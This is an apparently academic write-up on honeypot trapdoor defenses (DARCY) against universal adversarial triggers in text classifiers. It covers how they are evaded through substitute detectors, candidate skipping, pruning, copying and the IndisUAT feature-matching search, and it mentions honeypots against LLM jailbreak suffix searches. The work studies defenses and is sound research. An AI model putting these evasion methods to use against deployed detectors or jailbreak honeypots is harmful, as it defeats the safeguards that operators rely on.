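*Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses feature matching, which gives an attacked image the same kind of activations as ordinary images of the target class. To pass off a dog as a cat, the attacker first averages the activations of real cat images. The attacker also submits some standard attacks to the detector to see which it flags. The search then changes the dog image so that its activations move towards the cat average and away from those of the flagged attacks. A further constraint keeps the activations within the range that real cat images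 cover.

He and colleagues report that the attack bypasses trapdoors in every configuration and variant they tested. The attack treats the detector as a black box, so the attacker needs the detector's decisions on some test images but not the signature or threshold.

Feature matching is hard to counter because the same change to an image can fool both the classifier and the detector. The classifier computes its answer from the activations in its last layers, so an image whose activations there match those of ordinary cats will be labeled "cat". A detector that reads the same activations can't tell this image from an ordinary cat image. It would have to use activations from elsewhere in the network, and *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* reports that attacked inputs can look ordinary at one layer but not at others. However, the same paper also describes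 an attack that matches all layers at once.

### Would a trap for text be harder to avoid?

Researchers continued to use the honeypot idea after these attacks. DARCY plants trapdoor words in text classifiers, and *Training with Honeypots* (2026) extends the idea to large language models, using decoy answers that look harmful but are meant to be of little use to an attacker. Whether the attacks on image classifiers also work on text classifiers depends on how much they rely on properties of images.

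An attacker can slightly shift all 3,072 values in a small color photograph, so some combination of shifts usually makes the image less suspicious without losing the target class. In a trigger search, the attacker can only swap whole words, and three positions give much less room to balance the two goals. Such fine control isn't necessary, though, because the attacker can run the detector on each shortlisted word and discard those that raise the score, as Peng and colleagues later did when they applied feature matching to DARCY. There is also no limit on how much each swap can change the text, whereas Carlini could shift each pixel by only about 3% of its range.

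A universal trigger also has to get thousands of different texts past the detector with the same few words, whereas He and colleagues could fit a separate change to each image. A trigger search may also be more likely to fall into the trap, because a trapdoor is itself a universal pattern, which is what the search is designed to find. On the other hand, the attacker needs to find only one trigger that avoids the trap and can then use it everywhere, so even a very long search may be worthwhile. A trigger that escapes detection on half of all texts would still be useful.

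The trapdoor also leaves a classifier's natural weaknesses in place, and text classifiers seem to have many. Triggers that exploit these weaknesses often transfer between classifiers trained on the same data. Shan and colleagues found that attacks built on a clean image classifier failed against the version with a trapdoor. But if text triggers still transfer after a defender plants trapdoors, an attacker can avoid the trapdoors by searching for triggers on a clean classifier.

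## How DARCY plants trapdoors in a text classifier

DARCY, short for "Defending universAl tRigger's attaCk with honeYpot", adapts trapdoors from images to text. The defender picks a few words for each class and trains the classifier to output that class whenever they appear. A second network, the detector, learns to recognize the classifier's internal reaction to these words. In MultiLingual's *Researchers Present Cybersecurity Model at NLP Conference*, Thai Le said the aim was to make "the attacking job very easy" so that attackers fall into a trap.

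Le and colleagues illustrate the method with the words "queen" and "gambit", which protect the "positive" class in film reviews by baiting attackers who want negative reviews to pass as positive.

### Choosing the words

A good trapdoor is easy for the classifier to learn. "Awful" would be a poor choice for protecting the positive class, because the classifier would have to treat it as a sign of praise in some texts and of criticism in all others. Le and colleagues call the property they want fidelity. Let $h(x)$ be the output of the classifier's last layer for text $x$, and $c_{y'}$ the average of this output over ordinary texts of class $y'$. To protect class $\tilde{y}$, the defender looks for the word $w$ that solves

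$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{x:\, y \neq \tilde{y}} \; \sum_{y' \neq \tilde{y}} \cos\left( h(w; x), \, c_{y'} \right)$$

To choose a trapdoor word for the positive class, DARCY adds each candidate word to negative reviews and picks the one that makes the classifier's outputs least like its outputs for ordinary negative reviews. With only two classes, moving away from "negative" means moving towards "positive". In effect, the defender runs a crude trigger search, then uses training to strengthen the weakness it finds.

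An attacker who suspects a single strong trapdoor can avoid it, so DARCY plants $K$ words per class. This creates a risk of confusion. If "gambit" protects the positive class and a word with a similar embedding protects the negative one, the classifier has to give opposite answers to nearly the same input. Le and colleagues therefore limit the distance between the embeddings of any two trapdoors:

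$$\text{dist}(e_{w_i}, e_{w_j}) \begin{cases} \leq \alpha & \text{if } w_i \text{ and } w_j \text{ protect the same class} \\ \geq \beta & \text{if they protect different classes} \end{cases}$$

Testing every possible set of words would take too long, so the algorithm greedily adds one word at a time and never revisits a choice.

1. Train the classifier for one pass over the training data. After that, planting trapdoors should not move the boundaries between classes much, but the classifier can still learn new words easily.
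2. Compute the average output $c_y$ for every class.
3. For one class, collect the words within distance $\alpha$ of its existing trapdoors, and remove those within distance $\beta$ of another class's trapdoors. A class without trapdoors has no such neighborhood yet, so its first word can presumably come from anywhere in the vocabulary.
4. Draw $T$ of the remaining words at random.
5. Add each drawn word to texts from the other classes, average the outputs, and add up the similarities between this average and the averages of those classes.
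6. Keep the word with the lowest total and go on to the next class. Repeat until every class has $K$ trapdoors.

The printed algorithm starts the best similarity at 0, when it should start at a large number. It accepts only candidates that score 0 or less, so if all similarities are positive, it returns the first word it drew, which makes the choice random. The code that Le and colleagues ran probably did not have this error, since greedy and random selection gave different results in their experiments.

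In practice, they set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by counting neighbors instead of measuring distances, and found that each should cover at least 3,000 words. They drew 300 candidates at a time. They give the search time as $O(K|C||V|\log|V|)$, where $K$ is the number of trapdoors per class, $|C|$ the number of classes and $|V|$ the vocabulary size, so doubling the number of trapdoors doubles the time. Finding five trapdoors per class took about 14 seconds for the film reviews of MR and 96 seconds for AG News. The code probably averages over a sample of texts, because running every candidate on every MR training review of the other class would take about 13 million classifier runs, far too many for 14 seconds on one graphics card.

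On MR, the algorithm chose "reactive" and "utilizing" to protect the positive class and "cherry" and "time-vaulting" to protect the negative one. On SST, it chose "hard-to-swallow", "as-nasty" and "overmanipulative" for the positive class and "well-made" for the negative one. Fidelity should prevent such mismatches in sentiment, but Le and colleagues do not comment on them. They may have swapped the two lists by mistake, or the classifier may have learned too little about such rare compounds in a single pass for the similarity scores to mean much.

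Le and colleagues also warn that the algorithm might choose words that reflect social bias in the data. If the name of an ethnic group already pushes the classifier towards "negative", it could score well as a trapdoor. Planting it would strengthen the association, and the detector might then flag harmless texts that mention the group. Le and colleagues recommend adding constraints to prevent this before anyone deploys DARCY.

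### Planting them

To plant the trapdoors, the defender copies training texts from the other classes, adds the trapdoor words and changes the label to the protected class:

$$D_{\text{trap}}^{\tilde{y}} = \left\{ (S_{\tilde{y}}; x, \; \tilde{y}) \; : \; y \neq \tilde{y} \right\}$$

Here $S_{\tilde{y}}$ is the set of trapdoors for class $\tilde{y}$. The defender doesn't have to copy every text. The trapdoor ratio $\epsilon$ is the share of texts from the other classes that receive a copy. (This $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with the radius in adversarial training.) As in the image defense, the classifier then trains on ordinary and altered texts together:

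$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \gamma \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{trap}}(\theta)$$

The second term covers the altered texts for all classes, and the trapdoor weight $\gamma$ determines how much it counts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training data holds 4,000 positive and 4,000 negative reviews and that $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The defender copies 400 negative reviews, adds "queen gambit" to each and labels them positive. To protect the negative class, the defender also copies 400 positive reviews, adds a different pair of words to each and labels them negative. The classifier now trains on 8,800 texts. Each of the 400 copied negative reviews appears once in its original form with the label "negative" and once with "queen gambit" and the label "positive". The two versions are otherwise identical, so the classifier can fit both only by learning that "queen gambit"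 overrides the rest of the review.

The number of copies increases with the number of classes, because each text can serve as bait for every class but its own. If there are $N$ training texts in equally large classes, the defender adds $\epsilon(|C|-1)N$ copies. At a ratio of $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10% extra data for two classes and 30% for the four classes of AG News, but for 100 classes the copies would outnumber the ordinary texts by almost ten to one. Le and colleagues suggest letting similar classes share trapdoors to shorten the word search. This would also reduce the number of copies.

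They tried ratios from 0.1 to 1, and values up to 0.15 generally worked well. At higher ratios, the detector can memorize the planted words instead of learning to recognize words with a similar meaning. The recurrent network did best with a $\gamma$ of 0.75 or less, while the CNN and BERT were not sensitive to $\gamma$.

### How the trapdoors attract the search

A trigger search looks for words that minimize the classifier's loss for the target class, and planting a trapdoor creates words that make this loss very low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the target class is "positive" and the classifier gives a typical negative review a 5% probability of being positive. The loss is then $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.0. A natural trigger that raises the probability to 70% lowers the loss to 0.36. The classifier was trained on hundreds of reviews containing "queen gambit", so that phrase might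 raise the probability to 99% and lower the loss to 0.01, in which case a search that tests both triggers will keep "queen gambit".

However, the search first has to put a planted word on its shortlist. It builds the shortlist from the gradient at the current trigger, for example "the the", and DARCY's training does not make this gradient point towards "queen" or "gambit". The training only makes the loss low once those words are in the trigger. DARCY therefore relies on the search coming across a trapdoor at some point. The search has many opportunities to do so because it makes a new shortlist for every position and every batch, and planting several trapdoors per class gives it more. In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) later planted rare tokens in large language models to catch searches for jailbreak suffixes, and added a training term that gives a planted token a better gradient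 score than any ordinary one.

In an example run from *ACL2021 DARCY HoneypotDefenseNLP*, their code repository, Le, Park and Lee (2021) planted two trapdoors per class in a CNN trained on film reviews. "Unfunny" and "soulless" protected the negative class, and "bourne" and "masterful" protected the positive one. The trigger search for the negative class started from "lust" and ended at "soulless accumulate". The search for the positive class started from "pegs" and ended at "masterful masterful". Both triggers cut the classifier's accuracy to almost zero, and the detector's AUC was 96.5% for one and 97.7% for the other.

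Each trigger contains a planted word, as the defender intended. But critics might also use "soulless" and "masterful", and these words could have worked as triggers without being planted. Running the same search on a classifier without trapdoors would show how much the trapdoor training led the search to these words. Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from their search, and this run also doesn't show how the attack behaves under that restriction.

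Neither trigger contains both words of a planted pair. This may be a coincidence, or it may result from the training. If every altered text contains all of a class's trapdoors, as the formula implies, the classifier can learn to rely on one and largely ignore the others. A class with five trapdoors might then have fewer than five that attract the search.

### Recognizing attacked texts

Simply looking for the planted words would be an unreliable way to detect attacks. A rule that searched for the exact phrases "unfunny soulless" and "bourne masterful" would have missed both triggers in the example run. A rule that flagged any text containing one of the four words would have caught both, but it would also flag every ordinary review containing "masterful." It would still miss triggers made of other words. The classifier works with embeddings, so a word whose embedding is close to that of a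 planted word can have much the same effect. Le and colleagues note that the search may end at such a word.

DARCY's detector therefore looks at the classifier's reaction. It is a small network $G$ that reads the last-layer output $h(x)$ and returns the probability that the text contains a trigger. It trains on ordinary texts $x$ and on texts $x'$ with trapdoors:

$$\min_{\theta_G} \; \sum_{x} -\log\left(1 - G(h(x))\right) \; + \; \sum_{x'} -\log G(h(x'))$$

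The loss is low when $G$ is close to 0 for ordinary texts and close to 1 for texts with trapdoors. Le and colleagues print the formula with $G$ and $1-G$ swapped, which would train the network to return the probability that a text is ordinary. The version above matches their description of $G$.

In the running example, an attacker puts the trigger "queen queen" in front of a negative review. The classifier labels the review positive, but its last-layer output is more like the output for the 400 altered reviews than the output for real positive reviews, so the detector flags it. The detector adds very little work per text because it reuses an output the classifier already computes. With five trapdoors per class and a ratio of 0.1, training the detector took 2 seconds on MR and 69 seconds on AG News.

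The image defense of Shan and colleagues needs a stored signature and a threshold for each trapdoor, whereas DARCY uses one trained detector for all of them. The image defense can use random patterns as trapdoors because a random patch of noise resembles nothing in ordinary photographs. DARCY chooses its trapdoor words differently because the classifier has already learned meanings for words, and a random word may work against the class it is supposed to protect.

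### Results against the unchanged attack

Le and colleagues tested DARCY on attackers who had full access to the classifier but didn't know it contained trapdoors. Each attack ran the standard search from random starting words, and the results are averages over the target classes and at least three runs. Peng and colleagues later repeated the test with five trapdoors. Each table cell gives the TPR followed by the FPR.

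| Test set | Classifier | One trapdoor | Five trapdoors | Five trapdoors, repeated by Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | RNN | 100.0% / 0.2% | 99.5% / 1.0% | 100.0% / 7.9% |
| MR | CNN | 97.3% / 0.5% | 100.0% / 1.1% | 99.5% / 7.9% |
| MR | BERT | 84.0% / 3.9% | 100.0% / 4.0% | 91.7% / 13.0% |
| SJ | RNN | 99.2% / 0.3% | 96.0% / 1.2% | 94.0% / 9.3% |
| SJ | CNN | 95.9% / 0.8% | 100.0% / 1.5% | 99.8% / 13.7% |
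| SJ | BERT | 100.0% / 6.1% | 100.0% / 6.2% | 85.0% / 26.5% |
| SST | RNN | 99.9% / 6.8% | 100.0% / 0.8% | 94.3% / 29.0% |
| SST | CNN | 96.7% / 0.4% | 99.3% / 2.4% | 100.0% / 7.2% |
| SST | BERT | 83.6% / 1.6% | 100.0% / 1.6% | 89.4% / 1.6% |
| AG News | RNN | 99.8% / 5.4% | 99.8% / 6.8% | 100.0% / 41.3% |
| AG News | CNN | 99.7% / 2.0% | 100.0% / 11.0% | 100.0% / 8.9% |
| AG News | BERT | 78.7% / 0.1% | 95.4% / 0.1% | 91.1% / 27.5% |

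In Le and colleagues' own tests, five trapdoors caught 99% of attacked texts on average and at least 95% in every setting. One trapdoor worked nearly as well for the recurrent network and the CNN, but for BERT it missed about a fifth of the attacks on three of the four test sets. Le and colleagues don't explain why, but perhaps BERT has natural weaknesses strong enough that some attack searches find those instead of the single trapdoor.

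False alarms are a bigger problem. Le and colleagues write that the false positive rate is below 1% on average, but the figures in their table average 2.3% with one trapdoor and 3.1% with five. Their abstract claims a rate below 2% in most cases, which is true of seven of the twelve settings. If one text in 1,000 carries a trigger, a false positive rate of 3.1% means only about 3% of the alarms are real.

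Increasing the number of trapdoors per class from one to five did not always cause more false alarms. On AG News with a CNN, the FPR rose from 2.0% to 11.0%, possibly because five words for each of four classes make 20 planted words that ordinary news might resemble. On SST with a recurrent network, it fell from 6.8% to 0.8%. For BERT, it stayed almost the same on every test set, and the self-attack detector, which uses no trapdoors, had nearly the same FPR. Something other than the trapdoors must therefore determine BERT's false alarms, perhaps the choice of threshold.

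Peng and colleagues also found that DARCY catches most unchanged attacks, 95% on average. But their average FPR was 16%, about five times as high, and on AG News with a recurrent network the detector flagged 41% of ordinary texts. They used a different vocabulary of 330,000 words, about 200,000 of them randomly generated, so the algorithm may have had worse candidates to choose from. They may also have used a different threshold, but that alone can't explain their BERT results, which had both more false alarms and fewer detections. The high detection rate for unchanged attacks is therefore well supported, but the low FPR may depend on the set-up.

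The defense depends entirely on the detector, because DARCY does not make the classifier more robust. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the unchanged attack cut the accuracy of the protected recurrent networks and CNNs to between 0% and 9%, so a text that the detector misses will almost certainly get the wrong label. BERT was more accurate under attack on some test sets, with 64% on MR and 85% on SJ, so some of the triggers the detector caught there did little harm.

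### Effects on clean text

Le and colleagues measure performance on ordinary text by the F1 score, which is close to accuracy when classes are of similar size. They report that DARCY improves it by 0.34% on average, and they credit the additional training data. Their table doesn't show this gain. Compared with the scores listed beside the uncertainty detector, which leaves the classifier unchanged, the F1 score fell by an average of 0.9 points with one trapdoor and 0.4 points with five. These losses are small, and BERT mostly gained slightly. The CNN lost the most, dropping 4.3 points on MR and 3.7 on SST with one trapdoor. With five trapdoors, no classifier lost more than 1.8 points. One trapdoor did more harm than five, which is odd and may be due to chance, given the small number of runs.

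The F1 score also doesn't account for false alarms, because it counts an ordinary text as correct even if the detector flags it. For the CNN on AG News with five trapdoors, the F1 score is 88.8%, less than a point below that of the unprotected model. But if the system refuses to label flagged texts, 11% of ordinary news items get no label.

Peng and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy drops sharply as a defender adds more trapdoors, by about 35% for a CNN with 50. Shan and colleagues saw no such decline when they added trapdoors to image classifiers, but they needed only one pattern per class. Text classifiers of this kind are also small, and each planted word may appear in ordinary texts.

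Le and colleagues also compared the greedy algorithm with random selection, planting one trapdoor per class in a recurrent network. The classifier learned its task well with greedy selection at ratios of both 0.1 and 1, but random selection sometimes led to a low F1 score, especially on MR and SJ at a ratio of 1. At that ratio, half the training texts in a two-class set carry trapdoors, so a word that contradicts its new label can seriously disrupt training. Greedy selection's advantage matters less in normal use, since Le and colleagues recommend ratios of 0.15 or less. They left out AG News because of limited computing power.

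### A fake-news detector

The last test was closer to a real application. Le and colleagues returned to their fake-news detector, a CNN trained on more than 4,000 articles, which a three-token phrase had fooled almost completely. The phrase had barely affected readability. When 78 volunteers rated articles from 1 to 10, the largest change in the average rating was a drop from 8.2 to 7.5, for 100-word articles. The Gunning Fog index, a formula that estimates reading difficulty from sentence length and long words, rose by at most one point. But readers could still find the phrase odd, even if the article was easy to follow.

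DARCY with three trapdoors detected up to 99% of these attacks. It does not assume that the phrase comes at the end, so an attacker could not rely on moving it to the front to avoid detection. Le and colleagues do not report how many untampered articles the detector flagged. For a news site, this figure matters as much as the detection rate, because every false alarm delays one of these articles.

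## DARCY against attackers who know more

In the tests described so far, the attackers ran the standard search and did not know that the classifier contained trapdoors. Le and colleagues also tested DARCY against five other attackers, who differ in what they know and how they search. The table uses the researchers' names for these attackers.

| Attacker | Can inspect the classifier | Knows about the trapdoors | Can run the detector | Method |
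|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | yes | no | no | runs the standard search |
| Advanced | yes | no | no | skips the best candidate words |
| Adaptive | yes | yes | no | trains a substitute detector and avoids it |
| Advanced adaptive | yes | yes | no | does both |
| Oracle | yes | yes | yes | avoids the real detector |
| Black-box | no | no | no | searches on a copy of the classifier |

Le and colleagues designed these attacks themselves, and Carlini's break of the image trapdoors shows how much can depend on who runs an attack.

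### Skipping the best candidates

The advanced attacker uses the rank-skipping search, which ignores the 20 best candidate words at each step and chooses from the next 20. The table shows the TPR followed by the FPR.

| Test set | Classifier | One trapdoor | Five trapdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | RNN | 50.4% / 0.8% | 87.6% / 2.9% |
| MR | CNN | 47.0% / 0.4% | 85.5% / 3.2% |
| MR | BERT | 50.7% / 3.9% | 85.3% / 4.0% |
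| SJ | RNN | 43.9% / 0.6% | 87.9% / 2.4% |
| SJ | CNN | 46.6% / 4.9% | 92.0% / 4.3% |
| SJ | BERT | 41.0% / 6.1% | 100.0% / 6.2% |
| SST | RNN | 39.6% / 0.2% | 89.4% / 3.2% |
| SST | CNN | 19.6% / 0.9% | 71.5% / 5.4% |
| SST | BERT | 1.6% / 1.6% | 89.4% / 1.6% |
| AG News | RNN | 88.4% / 80.4% | 99.8% / 9.3% |
| AG News | CNN | 85.5% / 19.0% | 99.9% / 14.7% |
| AG News | BERT | 40.7% / 0.1% | 94.0% / 0.1% |

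One trapdoor per class is not enough, because with only one, the average TPR fell from 95% against the unchanged attack to 46%. For BERT on SST, the detector flagged attacked texts no more often than ordinary ones. With five trapdoors, the average fell only from 99% to 90%.

Many of the single-trapdoor rates on the two-class test sets are between 40% and 51%. Each is an average over both target classes, so a rate near 50% could mean that the search always fell into one class's trapdoor and never into the other's. Le and colleagues do not give separate figures for each class.

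The high detection rate for the recurrent network on AG News is misleading, because that detector also flagged 80.4% of ordinary news. In the test against the unchanged attack, the same set-up flagged 5.4%. Skipping candidates can't have caused the increase, because the attacker doesn't alter the ordinary texts used to measure false positives. The two tests probably used separately trained detectors. If so, training with a single trapdoor sometimes produces a useless detector.

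Five trapdoors help because they put more bait near the top of the attacker's list. Suppose each planted word has 15 neighbors with embeddings close enough to cause the same reaction in the classifier. One trapdoor then produces 16 bait words, and an attacker who skips the best 20 candidates may skip them all. Five trapdoors produce up to 80, twice as many as the attacker considers at each step, so the next 20 candidates may still be bait.

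Whether DARCY outperforms the self-attack detector also depends on the number of trapdoors. Against the rank-skipping search, the self-attack detector had an average TPR of 67%. DARCY with five trapdoors had a higher TPR in every setting except BERT on MR, where its TPR was 85.3% and the self-attack detector's was 95.2%. With one trapdoor, DARCY had the lower TPR in seven of the twelve settings.

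### Training a substitute detector

The adaptive attacker knows that the classifier contains trapdoors, but not which words they are, and cannot run the detector. The attack has three steps:

1. Run the standard trigger search against the protected classifier several times. Le and colleagues call each run a query.
2. Treat the resulting triggers as likely trapdoors. Add them to ordinary texts and train a substitute detector on the result, in the same way that DARCY trains the real one.
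3. Search again, this time for a trigger that fools the classifier without alerting the substitute.

Le and colleagues do not spell out how the last search balances its two goals. One natural objective is

$$\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)) - \lambda \log\left(1 - G'(h(t_{adv}; t))\right) \right]$$

where $G'$ is the probability, according to the substitute, that the text contains a trigger. The first term is low when the classifier gives the target class, and the second is low when the substitute sees nothing suspicious. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance.

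After ten searches, the attacker could lower the average TPR to nearly zero if the classifier had one trapdoor per class. With five or more trapdoors per class, the TPR was about 90% in most cases, and with ten or more it was above 98%. These results cover only MR and SJ, but Le and colleagues report similar patterns on the other test sets.

An example with invented numbers shows why a few more trapdoors make such a difference. Suppose "queen" is a trapdoor for the positive class and the attacker's first searches found it. Its loss as a trigger is 0.01, but the substitute gives it a 99% probability of being a trigger, which adds a penalty of 4.61 when $\lambda$ is 1. A natural trigger has a loss of 0.36, but the substitute gives it only a 5% probability, so the penalty is 0.05.

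| Trigger | Loss | Penalty from the substitute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "queen", a trapdoor the attacker found | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.62 |
| natural trigger | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| "gambit", a trapdoor the attacker missed | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

If "queen" is the only trapdoor, the search returns the natural trigger, which the real detector may well miss. If "gambit" is also a trapdoor and the first searches didn't find it, the search returns "gambit" instead of the natural trigger, and the real detector flags the text. The defense therefore works as long as the attacker has overlooked at least one trapdoor stronger than the natural triggers, which is more likely when there are more trapdoors.

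When there were many trapdoor words, choosing them at random worked about as well as using DARCY's greedy algorithm. On the CNN, however, the attacker found a much smaller share of the trapdoors when the greedy algorithm had chosen them.

### Do repeated searches reveal the trapdoors?

Le and colleagues found that running more searches hardly helped an attacker find more trapdoors or train a better substitute. The searches kept ending at the same few trapdoors, even from different starting words, so the detector's AUC stayed high. Le and colleagues contrast this with image trapdoors, which attackers can uncover after several queries.

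This evidence shows only that repeating the same search is a poor way to find all the trapdoors. If ten searches end at the same two triggers, the attacker has learned little more than they would from two searches. A more careful attacker would exclude each trigger they find, and words of similar meaning, from later searches. They could also retrain the substitute after every round. In the example, the second search ends at "gambit", so the attacker adds it to the substitute's training data and searches a third time, avoiding both trapdoors. Le and colleagues describe only one round of this.

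An attacker who repeats the process can't easily tell when to stop, because a natural trigger and an undiscovered trapdoor both fool the classifier and pass the substitute. An unusually low loss would suggest a trapdoor, but some natural triggers are also very strong.

The image attacks and the attacks on DARCY also differed in effort. Shan and colleagues report that Carlini's attacks on their defense ran for up to 10,000 optimization steps instead of stopping at convergence, which the researchers considered reasonable for a real attacker. The adaptive attacker in the main DARCY test ran ten searches with the standard settings.

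DARCY may still be harder to map. Carlini could estimate an image trapdoor's signature by averaging activations over many attacked images. The same average for text would describe only the trapdoors that the searches had reached. If the classifier reacted to all of a class's trapdoors alike, a substitute trained on a few would recognize the rest, and the attacker could avoid them all. The high detection rates with five or more trapdoors suggest that the substitute did not generalize this well.

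### Combining the two methods

The advanced adaptive attacker trains a substitute and skips the best candidates. With five or fewer trapdoors per class, raising the number of skipped candidates from 1 to 10 lowered the TPR by up to 20%. Le and colleagues describe DARCY as fully robust with 15 trapdoors. Greedy selection was much more robust than random selection with three or fewer trapdoors.

Le and colleagues then let the attacker skip up to 30 of the 40 candidates. The CNN was more vulnerable than the recurrent network or BERT. They write that 30 trapdoors per class "will guarantee a robust defense", but this is an experimental result, not a certificate.

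The number of trapdoors a defender needs therefore depends on the attack. Ten were enough against the substitute alone, 15 when the attacker also skipped up to ten candidates, and 30 when the attacker skipped up to 30. The limit of 40 candidates is only a search setting, so an attacker could consider 400 and skip 200 by running the classifier more times. Words further down the list should do less harm, but the ranking is only a rough estimate, and Le and colleagues do not report the accuracy under attack here either.

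Thirty trapdoors per class means 60 planted words for film reviews and 120 for the four classes of AG News. Finding them should take only about a minute and a half on MR. The larger drawback may be lower accuracy on ordinary text. Le and colleagues tabulate clean performance only for one and five trapdoors, and Peng and colleagues later measured a loss of about 35% for a CNN with 50.

### Pruning the trapdoors away

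An attacker with a copy of the classifier's parameters could also try to remove the trapdoors before searching for triggers. Trapdoors are backdoors planted by the owner, so tools for finding backdoors might reveal them. But several of these tools look for a few classes that behave differently from the rest, and DARCY plants trapdoors in every class. One of them, Neural Cleanse, stops working when more than 36% of classes have a backdoor, and it found none of the trapdoors when Shan and colleagues protected every class of their image classifiers. The outlier-word filter doesn't help the attacker because it checks texts, not models.

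An attacker can prune the model without first finding the trapdoors. Pruning deletes the parameters with the smallest values, and the attacker hopes that the trapdoors depend on them more than ordinary classification does. Le and colleagues pruned a CNN with trapdoors and measured its F1 score on ordinary text and the detector's AUC. Before pruning, a CNN with five trapdoors had F1 scores of 77% to 90%.

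| Test set | F1, 20% pruned | AUC, 20% pruned | F1, 50% pruned | AUC, 50% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 64.9% | 99.3% | 51.3% | 91.9% |
| SJ | 80.0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 99.4% |
| SST | 37.3% | 68.2% | 66.6% | 50.3% |
| AG News | 17.1% | 98.5% | 11.9% | 87.3% |

On MR and AG News, pruning ruined the classifier before it removed the trapdoors. The heavily pruned AG News classifier had an F1 score of 11.9%, close to the score of about 10% that a model would get by giving every news item the same label. DARCY's best result was on SJ, where the classifier still worked after losing half its parameters and the detector still caught nearly everything.

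On SST, pruning half the parameters lowered the detector's AUC to chance, while the classifier kept an F1 score of 66.6%. Oddly, the classifier did far worse with only 20% pruned, so these figures may vary a lot from run to run. Le and colleagues do not mention retraining the pruned model on ordinary text, which might restore much of its accuracy.

Even a successfully pruned model helps the attacker only if triggers built on it also work on the original, since the attacker can't change the classifier that the defender runs. Shan and colleagues found that image attacks built on pruned models fooled the original less than 5% of the time. Le and colleagues do not report this rate for pruned text classifiers, but their test of the black-box attacker suggests that triggers may transfer much better.

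### Attacking a copy

The black-box attacker can't inspect the classifier, so they train a copy to reproduce its predictions, run the trigger search on the copy, and use the resulting triggers on the original. If the copy inherits the trapdoors, the search should find them, and the original's detector should flag the triggers. The table shows results for the CNN, with trapdoors chosen by the greedy algorithm or at random.

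| Test set | Accuracy under attack, greedy | AUC, greedy | Accuracy under attack, random | AUC, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 4.6% | 74.2% | 3.8% | 85.3% |
| SJ | 0.3% | 87.2% | 2.9% | 76.8% |
| SST | 19.8% | 58.8% | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| AG News | 55.9% | 67.9% | 75.3% | 53.3% |

Le and colleagues' conclusion that the trapdoors carry over to some degree on every test set except SST is generous. When the novice attacked the CNN directly, the AUC was at least 94% on all four test sets. If the AUC is again the average of the TPR and the share of ordinary texts let through, and the FPR was a few percent, the greedy version caught about half the attacked texts on MR, three quarters on SJ, two fifths on AG News and a fifth on SST.

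An attacker who knew almost nothing therefore evaded DARCY more often than the novice, who had full access to the classifier. The novice's search found the trapdoors, whereas the other attacker's copy of the classifier seems to have reproduced its natural weaknesses more reliably than its trapdoors. On MR, triggers from the copy reduced the original classifier's accuracy to 4.6%.

Copies of image classifiers, by contrast, reliably inherited the trapdoors. Shan and colleagues explain that a useful copy needs many examples close to the boundaries between classes, and gathering them can transfer the trapdoors to the copy. For text, the copy may have been trained on too few examples of the planted words to learn their effect. Le and colleagues caution that the outcome depends heavily on the copying method and the test set.

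This result also matters for attackers who have the classifier's parameters, because they can use copies too. They could train a copy to ignore each trapdoor they find, which the inoculation experiments suggest would take few examples. They could then search the retrained copy for the next trigger, test it on the original classifier, and repeat. Attacks built on such copies almost never worked on image classifiers with trapdoors. Nobody has shown that text classifiers have the same protection, and the black-box results suggest that they do not.

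### Searching with the real detector

The oracle attacker can run DARCY's detector during the search, so the real detector $G$ replaces the substitute $G'$ in the objective above. Le and colleagues report that detection fell significantly regardless of the number of trapdoors, although going from one to five reduced the drop on the CNN. They conclude that access to the detector is key to a strong attack on this kind of defense.

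The earlier example shows why adding trapdoors no longer solves the problem. The substitute let "gambit" through because the attacker had never found that trapdoor, but the real detector learned from every planted word. With the real detector, "gambit" gets the same penalty as "queen", and its total rises from 0.06 to 4.62. The natural trigger, at 0.41, becomes the attacker's best choice. Planting 50 more words would add 50 candidates with high penalties, but the natural trigger would still be available.

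Additional trapdoors can help only if they also affect the natural triggers. The detector might learn a broader pattern that covers some natural triggers, though it could then flag more ordinary texts too. Or the extra training might make some natural triggers stop working, as Shan and colleagues suspect happens in image classifiers with several trapdoors per class. Either effect could explain the improvement on the CNN.

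DARCY's detector reuses the classifier's output, which makes it fast for the defender. The attacker already runs the classifier on every shortlisted word, so running the detector too adds almost no computation to the search.

This is the most convincing of the five results, because the defenders found the weakness in their own method and a better attack could only lower detection further. It matters less in practice if a defender can keep the detector secret. Shan and colleagues assume that defenders can do so, and that they can replace both the trapdoors and the detector after a leak. With DARCY, replacing them would mean retraining the classifier.

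The attackers in these tests have either full access to the detector or none, but many real attackers would have partial access. A website that rejects flagged texts reveals the detector's decision to anyone who submits a text. An attacker could find a few dozen promising triggers on a copy of the classifier, submit each with several different texts, and keep one that usually gets through.

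## IndisUAT, a trigger search that evades DARCY's detector

Le and colleagues conceded that an attacker who can run DARCY's detector can evade it. In September 2024, Peng and colleagues built a complete attack that exploits this weakness, IndisUAT ("indistinguishable universal adversarial triggers"), and measured how often the detector misses its triggers and how much harm they do. IndisUAT searches for a trigger that changes the classifier's answer but leaves the detector's output about the same as for ordinary text. The approach comes from the feature matching that He and colleagues used against trapdoors in image classifiers.

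### How the search works

IndisUAT adds one test to the standard trigger search.

1. Pick a target class at random and collect ordinary texts from the other classes that the detector lets through. Run the detector on them and store its outputs.
2. Start from a neutral trigger such as "the the the" and use the gradient to draw up a shortlist of words for a position.
3. Try each shortlisted word in the trigger, add the trigger to a batch of texts, and run both the classifier and the detector.
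4. Compare the detector's outputs with the stored ones, and discard every trigger for which the cosine similarity is below a limit $\tau$, normally 0.8.
5. Among the remaining triggers, keep the one that does the most harm to the classifier. Repeat until the trigger stops changing.

In symbols, the search looks for

$$\max_{t_{adv}} \; \mathcal{L}(t_{adv}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \cos\left( G(t_{adv}; x), \, G(x) \right) \geq \tau$$

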